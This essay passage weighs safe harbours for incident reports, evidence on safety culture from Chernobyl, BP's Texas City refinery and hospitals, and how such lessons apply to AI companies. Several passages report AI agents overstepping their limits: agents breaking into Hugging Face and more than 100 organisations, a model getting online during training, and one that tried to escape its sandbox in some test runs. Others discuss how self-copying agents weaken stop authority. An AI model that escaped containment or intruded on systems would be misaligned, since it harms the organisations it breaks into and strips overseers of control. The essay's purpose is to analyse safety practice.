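GovAI suggests trying out such protection, known as a safe harbour, for early and candid reports. In aviation, American law bars courts from using an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages, but victims can still sue and can use the facts that the investigators gathered. An AI company could receive similar protection for its analysis of the causes of an incident while remaining liable for the harm. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers, but they also insist that these should not leave a gap in liability.

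Security is a better reason for secrecy than liability, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it usually applies only until the flaw is repaired. A company can tell the victims and the software's maker at once, warn other developers that same week without the technical details, and publish the full account after the repair. Some material, such as users' private data, should stay confidential permanently. The NTSB makes a similar distinction when it publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the sound.

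Companies can disclose who knew of a warning and what they decided without helping an attacker much. This is also the information they have most reason to withhold, because it could show negligence. A safe harbour that covered only reports filed within a few days would at least discourage delay. The FAA's covers only reports filed within ten days.

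## Does a strong safety culture make catastrophes less likely?

Employees report near misses only if they expect to be listened to and not punished. These expectations are part of an organisation's safety culture. Many studies link a good safety culture to fewer workplace injuries, but whether it also prevents catastrophes is much harder to establish.

### How Chernobyl gave rise to the term

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. Later that year, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident. The group relied on Soviet accounts at that stage and mostly blamed the operators.

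By 1992 the group had better information and had changed its view. A 1983 test at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed that inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could briefly increase its power. The chief designer told other plants that changes would follow, but they did not come in time. The group attributed the accident to a poor safety culture among Soviet designers, operators and regulators, not only at the plant. Kroll and colleagues add that the Soviet leadership had demanded faster construction of nuclear plants. The plant had planned its own test for 25 April but delayed it for many hours, into the night, because nearby factories needed the power to meet their quotas. The night shift did not recognise the danger.

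In 1991 the advisory group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make nuclear safety an "overriding priority". Attitudes are hard to observe, so it helps to look at four kinds of behaviour, which anyone with access to a company's records could check:

| Part of the culture | What to check | An example from OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
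| Leaders' choices under pressure | What did they delay or cancel because of a doubt about safety? | They shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| A questioning attitude | Do staff investigate a surprise before they carry on? | On-call staff advised on 27 June that the hacking test could continue |
| Reporting of bad news | How long does a warning take to reach someone who can act? | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard about a message board that a team saw in May |
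| The response to it | What did the company change, and how did it treat the person who reported the problem? | After the break-in at Hugging Face, it told responders to pause a run unless they could quickly show that an alert was false |

OpenAI looks better on the first and last of these than on the other two, so a single verdict on its culture would be misleading.

### How organisations treat a messenger

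The American sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. He set out three types in *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004):

| Type | Treatment of messengers | Response to failure | If an engineer saw an agent online without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Managers punish them | Managers look for a scapegoat | The manager tells the engineer to keep quiet |
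| Bureaucratic | Managers ignore them | Managers apply the rules | The engineer files a report, and it stays with one team |
| Generative | Managers train people to bring bad news | People look for the causes | The manager thanks the engineer and warns every team that runs agents |

From what is known, OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in best fits the bureaucratic type. The warning from May did not reach the people who needed it, but there is no public evidence that anyone suppressed it. Kroll and colleagues give an example from Meta that is closer to the pathological type. The chief operating officer there named her conference room "Only Good News".

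People may also keep quiet without any threat from a manager. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told a workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), that steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative discourage people from speaking up. In the 1990s she compared eight hospital nursing teams and expected the best-led ones to make fewer medication errors. Those teams had more errors on record, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. A rising number of reports can therefore be a good sign. At the same workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for an accident-free record can give them a reason to hide accidents.

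Nicole Forsgren and colleagues used Westrum's culture types in large surveys of software teams, published in *Accelerate* (2018). Teams that described their culture as generative also said they delivered software faster and more reliably. This evidence comes closest to the work of an AI company, but the same people rated both the culture and the results, and the surveys did not measure accidents.

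### The evidence on injuries and hospital deaths

Researchers usually measure safety climate, which is how employees rate their organisation's commitment to safety at a given time, and compare the ratings with injury records. Sharon Clarke (2006) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between better ratings and fewer accidents, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in accidents. *Safety at Work* (Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011) pooled 203 samples covering 186,440 workers and found that, of the job resources studied, a supportive environment was most consistently linked to safety.

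These studies do not establish that safety culture prevented injuries. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) compared studies that measured safety climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards, and found that injuries predicted later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Money may also explain part of the link, since a profitable company can afford both good equipment and managers with time to listen.

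Trials with a comparison group are more convincing. In 2002 the psychologist Dov Zohar reported one in which supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell in their groups, while behaviour in the comparison groups did not change. In American veterans' hospitals, Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied training in which surgical teams practised briefings and learned to challenge one another. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 percent in the 74 hospitals that had the training and by 7 percent in the 34 still waiting for it. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so those that had the training may have differed in other ways.

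A well-known programme in Michigan shows why a comparison group matters. It combined a checklist for inserting catheters with efforts to improve safety culture in 103 intensive care units. Over 18 months, bloodstream infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. England then introduced a similar programme in stages. Infections fell there too, but they also fell in units that had not yet joined, so other causes probably explain much of the improvement.

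Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) compared a staff survey at nearly all American nuclear plants with the plants' performance. Plants with better scores tended to perform better in the same year, but the scores were less strongly linked to performance in the following year. In Norway, Trond Kongsvik and colleagues (2011) found more oil and gas leaks on offshore installations where workers rated the safety climate worse. Leaks are more informative about the risk of catastrophe than cuts and falls, because a large leak can destroy a platform.

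### Texas City's good injury record

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid overflowed through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP had been tracking personal injuries closely, and the refinery's injury rate was low. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that this low rate had given BP a false picture of the danger.

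Injury rates mostly count common accidents such as falls, burns and strained backs. A company can reduce them with handrails and gloves while the gauges on its towers deteriorate. A faulty gauge may injure nobody for years and then contribute to 15 deaths in one afternoon. After a merger, BP had also told its refineries to cut fixed costs by a quarter. The cuts affected maintenance and training but did not raise the injury rate.

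A survey of the refinery's culture gave a much better warning. In late 2004 the plant's manager hired consultants, who surveyed more than 1,000 employees. In January 2005 they reported that they had never seen a site where the notion "I could die today" was so real to so many workers. BP did not act on the warning in time.

Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded while company managers were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. Both cases show that a site can have a good injury record and still have a major hazard, so the record does not prove that the site is safe. Researchers chose these cases after the disasters had happened, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this occurs.

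No study is likely to measure the effect of culture on catastrophes directly, because catastrophes are too rare. Large nuclear power reactors have melted down about once per 4,000 reactor-years. If a good culture halved that rate, researchers would need about 190,000 reactor-years from plants with a good culture, and as many from plants with a poor one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Reactors worldwide have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

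AI companies could repeat BP's mistake by counting the harmful answers their chatbots give. The count might fall every month while agents train on a network with an open route to the internet. To detect that danger, a company would have to count events more closely related to it, such as unauthorised connections, late responses to alerts and overdue repairs.

### Why nobody can install a culture

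Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, criticised the whole approach in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). As Kroll and colleagues summarise her argument, engineers treat culture as something a company can install, like an operating system, but she sees it as something people produce together over time, often with unequal power. She also objected that talk of culture directs attention to workers' attitudes and away from the managers who set budgets and deadlines. For example, changing an engineer's attitude will not help much if she ignores an alert because a pause would anger her boss.

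Her objection does not rule out training, since the veterans' hospitals seem to have benefited from it. But those teams practised something the hierarchy had discouraged. Kroll and colleagues argue that a culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the organisation has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. An AI company that teaches its engineers to speak up and then promotes only those who release models on time undermines its own training.

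Appointing an official critic has similar limits. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates had little effect when they did not believe their own criticism or when others treated it as a formality. The dissent reports that OpenAI plans to require before training runs could have the same weakness. A critic who really doubts the plan, can see the evidence and can influence the decision is more useful than one who objects only because they were assigned to.

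Silbey's argument also affects how to read a survey. A high score may mean that employees are safe, that they are loyal, or that they don't believe the survey is anonymous. Managers whose bonus depends on the score will find ways to raise it. Differences between groups are often more informative than the average. If senior managers say that anyone can stop a run but night-shift engineers say they cannot, the company has found a problem it can fix.

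### David Robinson's account of OpenAI

David Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in *The Atlantic* in early October 2026. Mowshowitz quotes much of the essay. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He wants AI companies to use such expertise and to add layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

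According to the Financial Express, David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, described incidents like the Hugging Face break-in as "typical of the industry", given how quickly and flexibly people work. In WBOI's interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that OpenAI's way of working had suited chatbots, but that agents need far more rigour. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his view that he should have stayed to push for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible.

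Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he was not a programmer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the technical teams' work to outsiders, so he may have known less about how security staff handled an alert at night. His remark about colleagues covers only people he had met. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing how many of its staff have worked in aviation or nuclear safety, and what authority they have.

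OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* says the company also mentioned stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. The pauses of 2026 support this reply, because OpenAI lost time and at least one planned product to them. But Robinson had complained about habits and missing expertise, and we cannot tell from new security measures whether either has changed.

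Joshua Achiam partly agreed with Robinson, and his agreement carries extra weight because he still works at OpenAI. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called it "substantial and correct" that AI has not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields. He thought that practices from a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation had to improve. He was speaking of the whole field, though, and did not call OpenAI's culture broken.

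### Anthropic and the other companies

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that this shows in conversations with its technical staff. He also reports meeting people there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things than their rivals. These are one commentator's impressions, but such confidence would be a serious problem, since Anthropic took about three months to notice that its own models had broken into other organisations. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

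The best-known independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores, out of 4.3, as 2.66 for Anthropic (C+), 2.28 for OpenAI (C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, the area closest to culture, the best grade was a B and four companies got an F. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to deal with existential threats.

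The experts worked from public information and from what the companies told them. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so their grades may partly reflect their failure to respond. Mistral objected that the criteria do not suit its open models. The index mainly measures what companies publish and promise, which helps identify broken promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

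Such a rating can miss serious problems. The institute released this one on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic came first with only a C+, but its models had been breaking into outside organisations since April. Nobody at the company knew this yet, so the experts could not take it into account.

A staff survey might have come closer, as it did at Texas City. No frontier AI company appears to have published a survey of its safety culture. The nearest substitute is the petition asking the US government to slow the development of frontier AI. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, said that she and 1,385 others had signed it, which she guessed was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier companies (quoted in Mowshowitz). The signatures show that many employees are worried about the pace of development. But people chose whether to sign,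 and the petition did not cover whether managers listen to bad news.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the company told AFP on 1 October that it had "parted ways with three individuals" who had mishandled sensitive information. Neither side disputes the dismissals, but they disagree about the reasons.

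OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its Astra model. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's security staff asked to see the three researchers' phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. All three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything.

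| Researcher | The researcher's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | His job was to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI told him verbally that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way | The messaging app was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, after removing company secrets and with permission to speak to Greenblatt | He broke clear policies on sensitive information |
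| Wang | She opened an executive's email by accident, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still taking shape while they worked on it. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI answered on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI did not say what the further breach was.

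Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets and may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI was open to criticism before the dismissals. In September Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Whoever is right, OpenAI's other employees saw three people who had raised concerns lose their jobs, and they do not know which act the company considered unacceptable. Under a just culture, people know in advance which conduct their employer will punish. OpenAI could publish its rules on contact with evaluators, with examples of what they allow, which would reassure staff without revealing anything about the three.

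### Which practices have evidence behind them

| Practice | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training teams to brief one another and challenge superiors | A larger fall in surgical deaths than in hospitals still waiting for the training | Whether it works for engineers, and for rare accidents |
| Giving supervisors regular feedback on how they treat safety | A trial with comparison groups | Its effect on anything worse than minor injuries |
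| Managers who visibly put safety first | Many studies linking it to fewer injuries | Which causes which |
| Tracking events close to a disaster, such as leaks | Texas City and the Norwegian study | Which events matter most at an AI company |
| Appointing an official critic | Experiments with mostly weak results | Whether a critic with real power does better |
| Hiring safety experts from aviation and nuclear power | Robinson's testimony, with Achiam's partial agreement | Whether it reduces incidents |
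| Letting staff speak freely with outside evaluators | The dismissed researchers' testimony, and METR's fuller account of the Hugging Face attack | How to protect real secrets |

Weak evidence is a poor reason to reject the cheaper practices. Hiring a few engineers with reactor safety experience would cost far less than pausing training for two weeks, and a company would soon learn whether their advice was useful. But none of these studies justifies relaxing a technical barrier because the staff are careful. In the best study, surgical deaths fell by 18 percent with the training and by 7 percent without it. That improvement is worthwhile for a hospital, but an improvement of that size is far too small to make up for leaving a test network open to the internet.

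## Do lessons from reactors and aircraft carry over to AI?

Hiring a reactor engineer helps an AI company only to the extent that the company's safety problems resemble those of a reactor. The problems may differ in six ways. Nobody has a settled theory of how AI models behave, each version can do things the last one could not, and companies have little experience of running such systems. Agents may work around their limits, a failure may spread from one computer to many, and the worst failure might leave no chance to try again. Other industries have faced similar problems, but rarely all of them at once.

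### Working without a theory

In April 2018 a fan blade broke on an American airliner, and one passenger died. Investigators found that a crack had grown from the root until the blade failed after 32,636 flights. Fifteen other cracked blades had averaged about 33,000 flights. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this investigation as an example of serious work. An airline can use such figures to decide when to inspect its blades. AI developers cannot explain or predict a model's misbehaviour in the same way. This most weakens failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees, which depend on knowing how the parts can fail.

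Drug developers often lack a theory too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Developers therefore test a new drug on a few volunteers, then on patients, then on larger groups, and a regulator can stop them between stages. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers a new antibody, TGN1412, a few minutes apart. All six survived but suffered organ failure, even though the dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. European regulators then advised researchers to wait between dosing the first volunteers. An AI company could similarly start with one agent and few permissions, and wait before adding more. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested.

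A new drug has to go through its own trials, however similar it is to an old one. Aircraft makers can rely partly on earlier approvals, which saves work but helped Boeing present the 737 MAX as a variant of a familiar aircraft. A new AI model is more like a new drug, since a change in training can affect any of its behaviour. A safety case therefore goes out of date with each new version, and staff have less time to develop the habits of a high-reliability organisation. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence for each generation. Developers would also have to keep better records. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools save every version of the code automatically, but developers record their reasons for changing requirements haphazardly, if at all. They find careful tracing only in highly regulated software,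 such as flight control.

The shortage of operating experience mainly weakens probabilistic risk assessment. Nuclear engineers had the same shortage around 1950, so they relied on distance. A US government committee proposed keeping the public a minimum distance from each reactor. The distance in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, which would be about 17 miles for a modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat. Engineers could apply this rule without estimating how likely an accident was. They later enclosed reactors in strong containment buildings, and regulators allowed these reactors closer to towns. An AI company could likewise restrict its agents' access more tightly as their abilities grow, and relax the limits only after it has tested the barriers that contain them.

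Some of the missing experience is already in records that nobody has studied. Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to establish the full extent of agents' unauthorised intrusions and damage, which had affected more than 100 organisations.

### A component that looks for gaps

An AI agent pursuing a goal may try one way after another to get past a safeguard, which a faulty pump does not do. If five of a building's 1,000 doors are unlocked, someone who tries one door at random has a 0.5 percent chance of getting in, but someone who tries every door is certain to get in. An engineer who assumes that safeguards fail at random, as in a simple fault tree, calculates the first probability and so may underestimate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

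According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a closed environment for running software, in 1.5 percent of test runs. If ordinary runs had the same rate and were independent, which may not be true, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs would be 78 percent. Companies should therefore plan for such attempts as routine events.

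Security engineers have always had opponents who look for weaknesses, so they assume an attacker knows the design, pay outsiders to find flaws, and limit what any one account can do. Military forces apply a two-person rule to nuclear weapons so that no individual can act alone. These methods carry over well to AI. But security engineers usually expect some attacks to succeed and plan to recover from them, and they do not normally train the attacker. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, told WBOI that AI companies are training models that are very good at breaking out of sandboxes. If a model becomes better at escaping than people are at containing it, he said, they will have to rely on it wanting to do the right thing. Security engineering offers no method for giving a model that motivation.

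A software failure can spread to computers worldwide, whereas a meltdown at one nuclear plant does not cause a meltdown in another country. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to spread quietly across the internet, but it copied itself too often and overloaded thousands of computers. The US government responded by funding a permanent emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and disrupted airlines and banks. Kroll and colleagues write that it stopped "a large fraction of the world's computers", but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of Windows machines. A fault in a small share of computers can therefore disrupt essential services.

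CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a few machines before sending them to the rest. This protects customers against a supplier's mistake, but not against an AI agent that spreads by copying itself. Copying weakens stop authority more than it weakens other safeguards, because halting one run achieves little if copies are running elsewhere. Copying also makes a safety case for a single site less useful.

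### When nobody can learn from the accident

Accident investigation and incident reporting help only if people survive to apply the lessons. Barkett and colleagues warn that an AI failure might be too large to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to learn from. Near misses would still be useful if they resembled the final failure.

Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. The scientists could calculate the danger because they understood the physics, and the result reassured them.

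Even calculations based on good physics were sometimes wrong. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. AI developers would have to make a comparable calculation with a much weaker theory than the bomb's designers had.

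### How much of the old practice is enough?

Kroll and colleagues believe the lessons apply in full because AI is "not so novel". They say the belief that machine learning is unique has led to widespread neglect of traditional work on software requirements. They argue that strange behaviour is common in ordinary machines too. On one space shuttle mission, for example, a crack turned one kind of electronic component into another, and the control units then read the same sensors differently.

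The main precedent Kroll and colleagues cite is site reliability engineering, which technology companies use to keep online services running. A service that aims to be available 99.9 percent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it uses up this "error budget", the team delays new features. This is good evidence that companies with complex, constantly changing software can accept limits on releases. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent a catastrophe because, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, site reliability engineering accepts "the right amount" of failure, while safety engineers try to avoid defined losses entirely.

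Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from hypothetical future inventions, because they think it distracts people from how risk arises in real systems. This is a fair warning against neglecting present harms. But they list limited imagination among the causes of poor risk perception. They also recommend premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and looks for reasons, and an AI company that did this for its next model would have to consider risks from a future invention.

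Robinson agrees that companies need the existing expertise but thinks it covers only part of the problem. He points to commercial aviation, which has backups in case a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports one of his examples of OpenAI falling short. When a model in training got online in September, the monitoring system should have shut it down automatically but only alerted staff.

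In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Robinson called alignment "a science problem" rather than an engineering problem, because people do not yet know how to solve it. He says companies need new science, and he wants it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. This demands much more than hiring safety experts, because nobody knows how long the research will take. Mowshowitz supports both demands but thinks that even the careful culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for superintelligence.

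Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement contrasts AI companies with air traffic control and NASA, which study surprises closely because small malfunctions can combine into a disaster. It also cites NASA's limit of a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew of a rocket. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, which is 27 to 68 times as high. The comparison is rough because Amodei gave a personal estimate for AI as a whole, while NASA's limit applies to a single mission. NASA is also a surprising model, given that it lost the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and their crews.

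They argue that better practice would not be enough, because developers grow AI models instead of designing them piece by piece, and humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligent one. Under those conditions, the supplement says, "no one is in a position to do this safely". Companies can still learn from small accidents if failures in weaker models predict those of stronger ones, but the earlier lessons may not help if a far more capable model fails in a new way.

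### The dispute over iterative deployment

Some people at OpenAI defend "iterative deployment", the company's term for releasing systems gradually, finding problems as people use them, and improving the safeguards. The strongest argument for it rests on a dilemma that Barkett and colleagues take from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. People can control a technology most easily early on, but they understand its effects only after wide use. Releasing weak models early is one way to learn about those effects while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

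Robinson rejects this approach for today's agents. In his resignation essay, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI's approach starts with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", and that after a severe enough failure there might be no further iteration. According to Globes, he also cited a warning by Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

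Miles Brundage helped popularise iterative deployment and now regrets it. He worked at OpenAI for more than six years, leading its policy research and then advising it on preparing for artificial general intelligence (*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*). In a public exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Brundage wrote that iterative deployment may briefly have made sense in the days of GPT-3, a 2020 model. He thinks it no longer does, now that people have linked many deaths to AI and much greater dangers are approaching.

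An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied that Brundage had nothing to regret, because iterative deployment had been "a massive success". If AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, roon argued, people will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage answered that he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knew about, which speeds up releases without speeding up learning. He had no objection to getting real-world experience. He regretted that the term "iterative deployment" had given people a licence to be sloppy.

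They therefore disagree less about learning from use than about what companies have used it to justify. But nothing short of a final catastrophe could count against roon's argument if a smooth release proves that the method is safe and an accident proves that it teaches lessons. The Hugging Face break-in does not support the argument, because it happened during an internal test.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The case shows why the dispute is hard to settle. It supports roon's position in that wide use revealed how serious the problem was. But it also supports Brundage's, because OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

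Companies could collect evidence that would help to decide between the two:

| Question | Answer that favours gradual release | Answer that favours Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company know about a fault before users met it? | Rarely | Often |
| Could a longer test have found it? | No, it appeared only among millions of users | Yes, within a few weeks |
| Did the release lead to a repair? | Yes, and the next model did not have the fault | No, the fault returned |
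| Would a smaller release have taught as much? | No | Yes |

A company has the records to answer most of these questions, but outsiders usually do not. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, that models inside the companies have not always gone through much safety testing. He added that, judging by recent incidents, published evaluations may not represent how companies have used the models. If so, outsiders can learn little about the danger of internal use from a record of safe public releases.

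The evaluators who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 may provide some of the missing evidence. According to Mowshowitz, one of the four organisations, Goodfire, will study the internals of models and help monitor training runs. If the evaluators find serious faults during training, companies will have less reason to say that only release could have revealed them. Roon's case will be stronger if the evaluators miss faults that customers soon discover.

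Barkett and colleagues suggest a form of gradual release that both sides might accept. A company would need positive evidence of safety before each wider release, and someone outside the management chain responsible for shipping would have the power to stop it. Drug trials work in much the same way. Under the weaker version, the company goes ahead, as NASA did with Challenger, unless someone proves that the model is dangerous.

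### What strict practice would cost

Strict rules and delay can themselves cause harm. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that flying is now so safe that looser rules might save lives, because cheaper tickets would lead more people to fly instead of drive. Slow approval of a good drug also hurts patients waiting for it. Altman made a similar argument about AI in an October interview reported by Dnews, saying that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and for keeping power in people's hands. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control. His argument therefore supports tolerating some fraud or misuse, but not leaving an open route out of a test network that holds capable agents.

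Strict practice might also help less careful rivals by slowing careful companies down. Suppose that only the first powerful model built could cause a disaster. To use invented figures, the chance of disaster is 1 percent if a careful company builds it and 5 percent if its rival does. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of finishing first, the total risk is 1.8 percent. Now suppose strict practice halves the careful company's risk to 0.5 percent. If the delay raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 40 percent, the total risk rises to 2.3 percent, but if it raises that chance only to 25 percent, the total falls to about 1.6 percent. In this example, strict practice reduces the total risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 29 percent.

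The calculation favours precautions that take little effort, such as closing an unnecessary connection, and rules that bind every competitor. Trump has rejected proposed restrictions because he thinks they would hold back American companies against Chinese ones, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). He also considers existing law enforcement and courts sufficient. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also opposes Amodei's plan for a slowdown but says that laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies train on, so he has a commercial interest in fast development. His position is still consistent, because unsafe laboratories can shut down without safe ones slowing down.

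Rivals sometimes have a reason to enforce standards on one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up a joint institute to inspect each other's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Kroll and colleagues think technology companies have recognised such a shared interest only unevenly. They expect outside pressure, such as regulation, to be necessary where safety conflicts with a company's own interests.

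Staff can also end up following procedures instead of using their judgement. Kroll and colleagues warn that a lot of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none. An engineer who spends the day filling in forms has less time to investigate an odd result. The danger is greater at an AI company, because a checklist written for a chatbot may not cover what an agent released a year later can do.

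But if managers judge every case as it arises, the next deadline can influence their decisions. The error budget is a useful compromise because managers agree on the limit before they know which product it will delay. They can still override it, but must then hold a formal review of what happened. An AI company could use the same approach for unauthorised connections from a test network, with a budget of zero.
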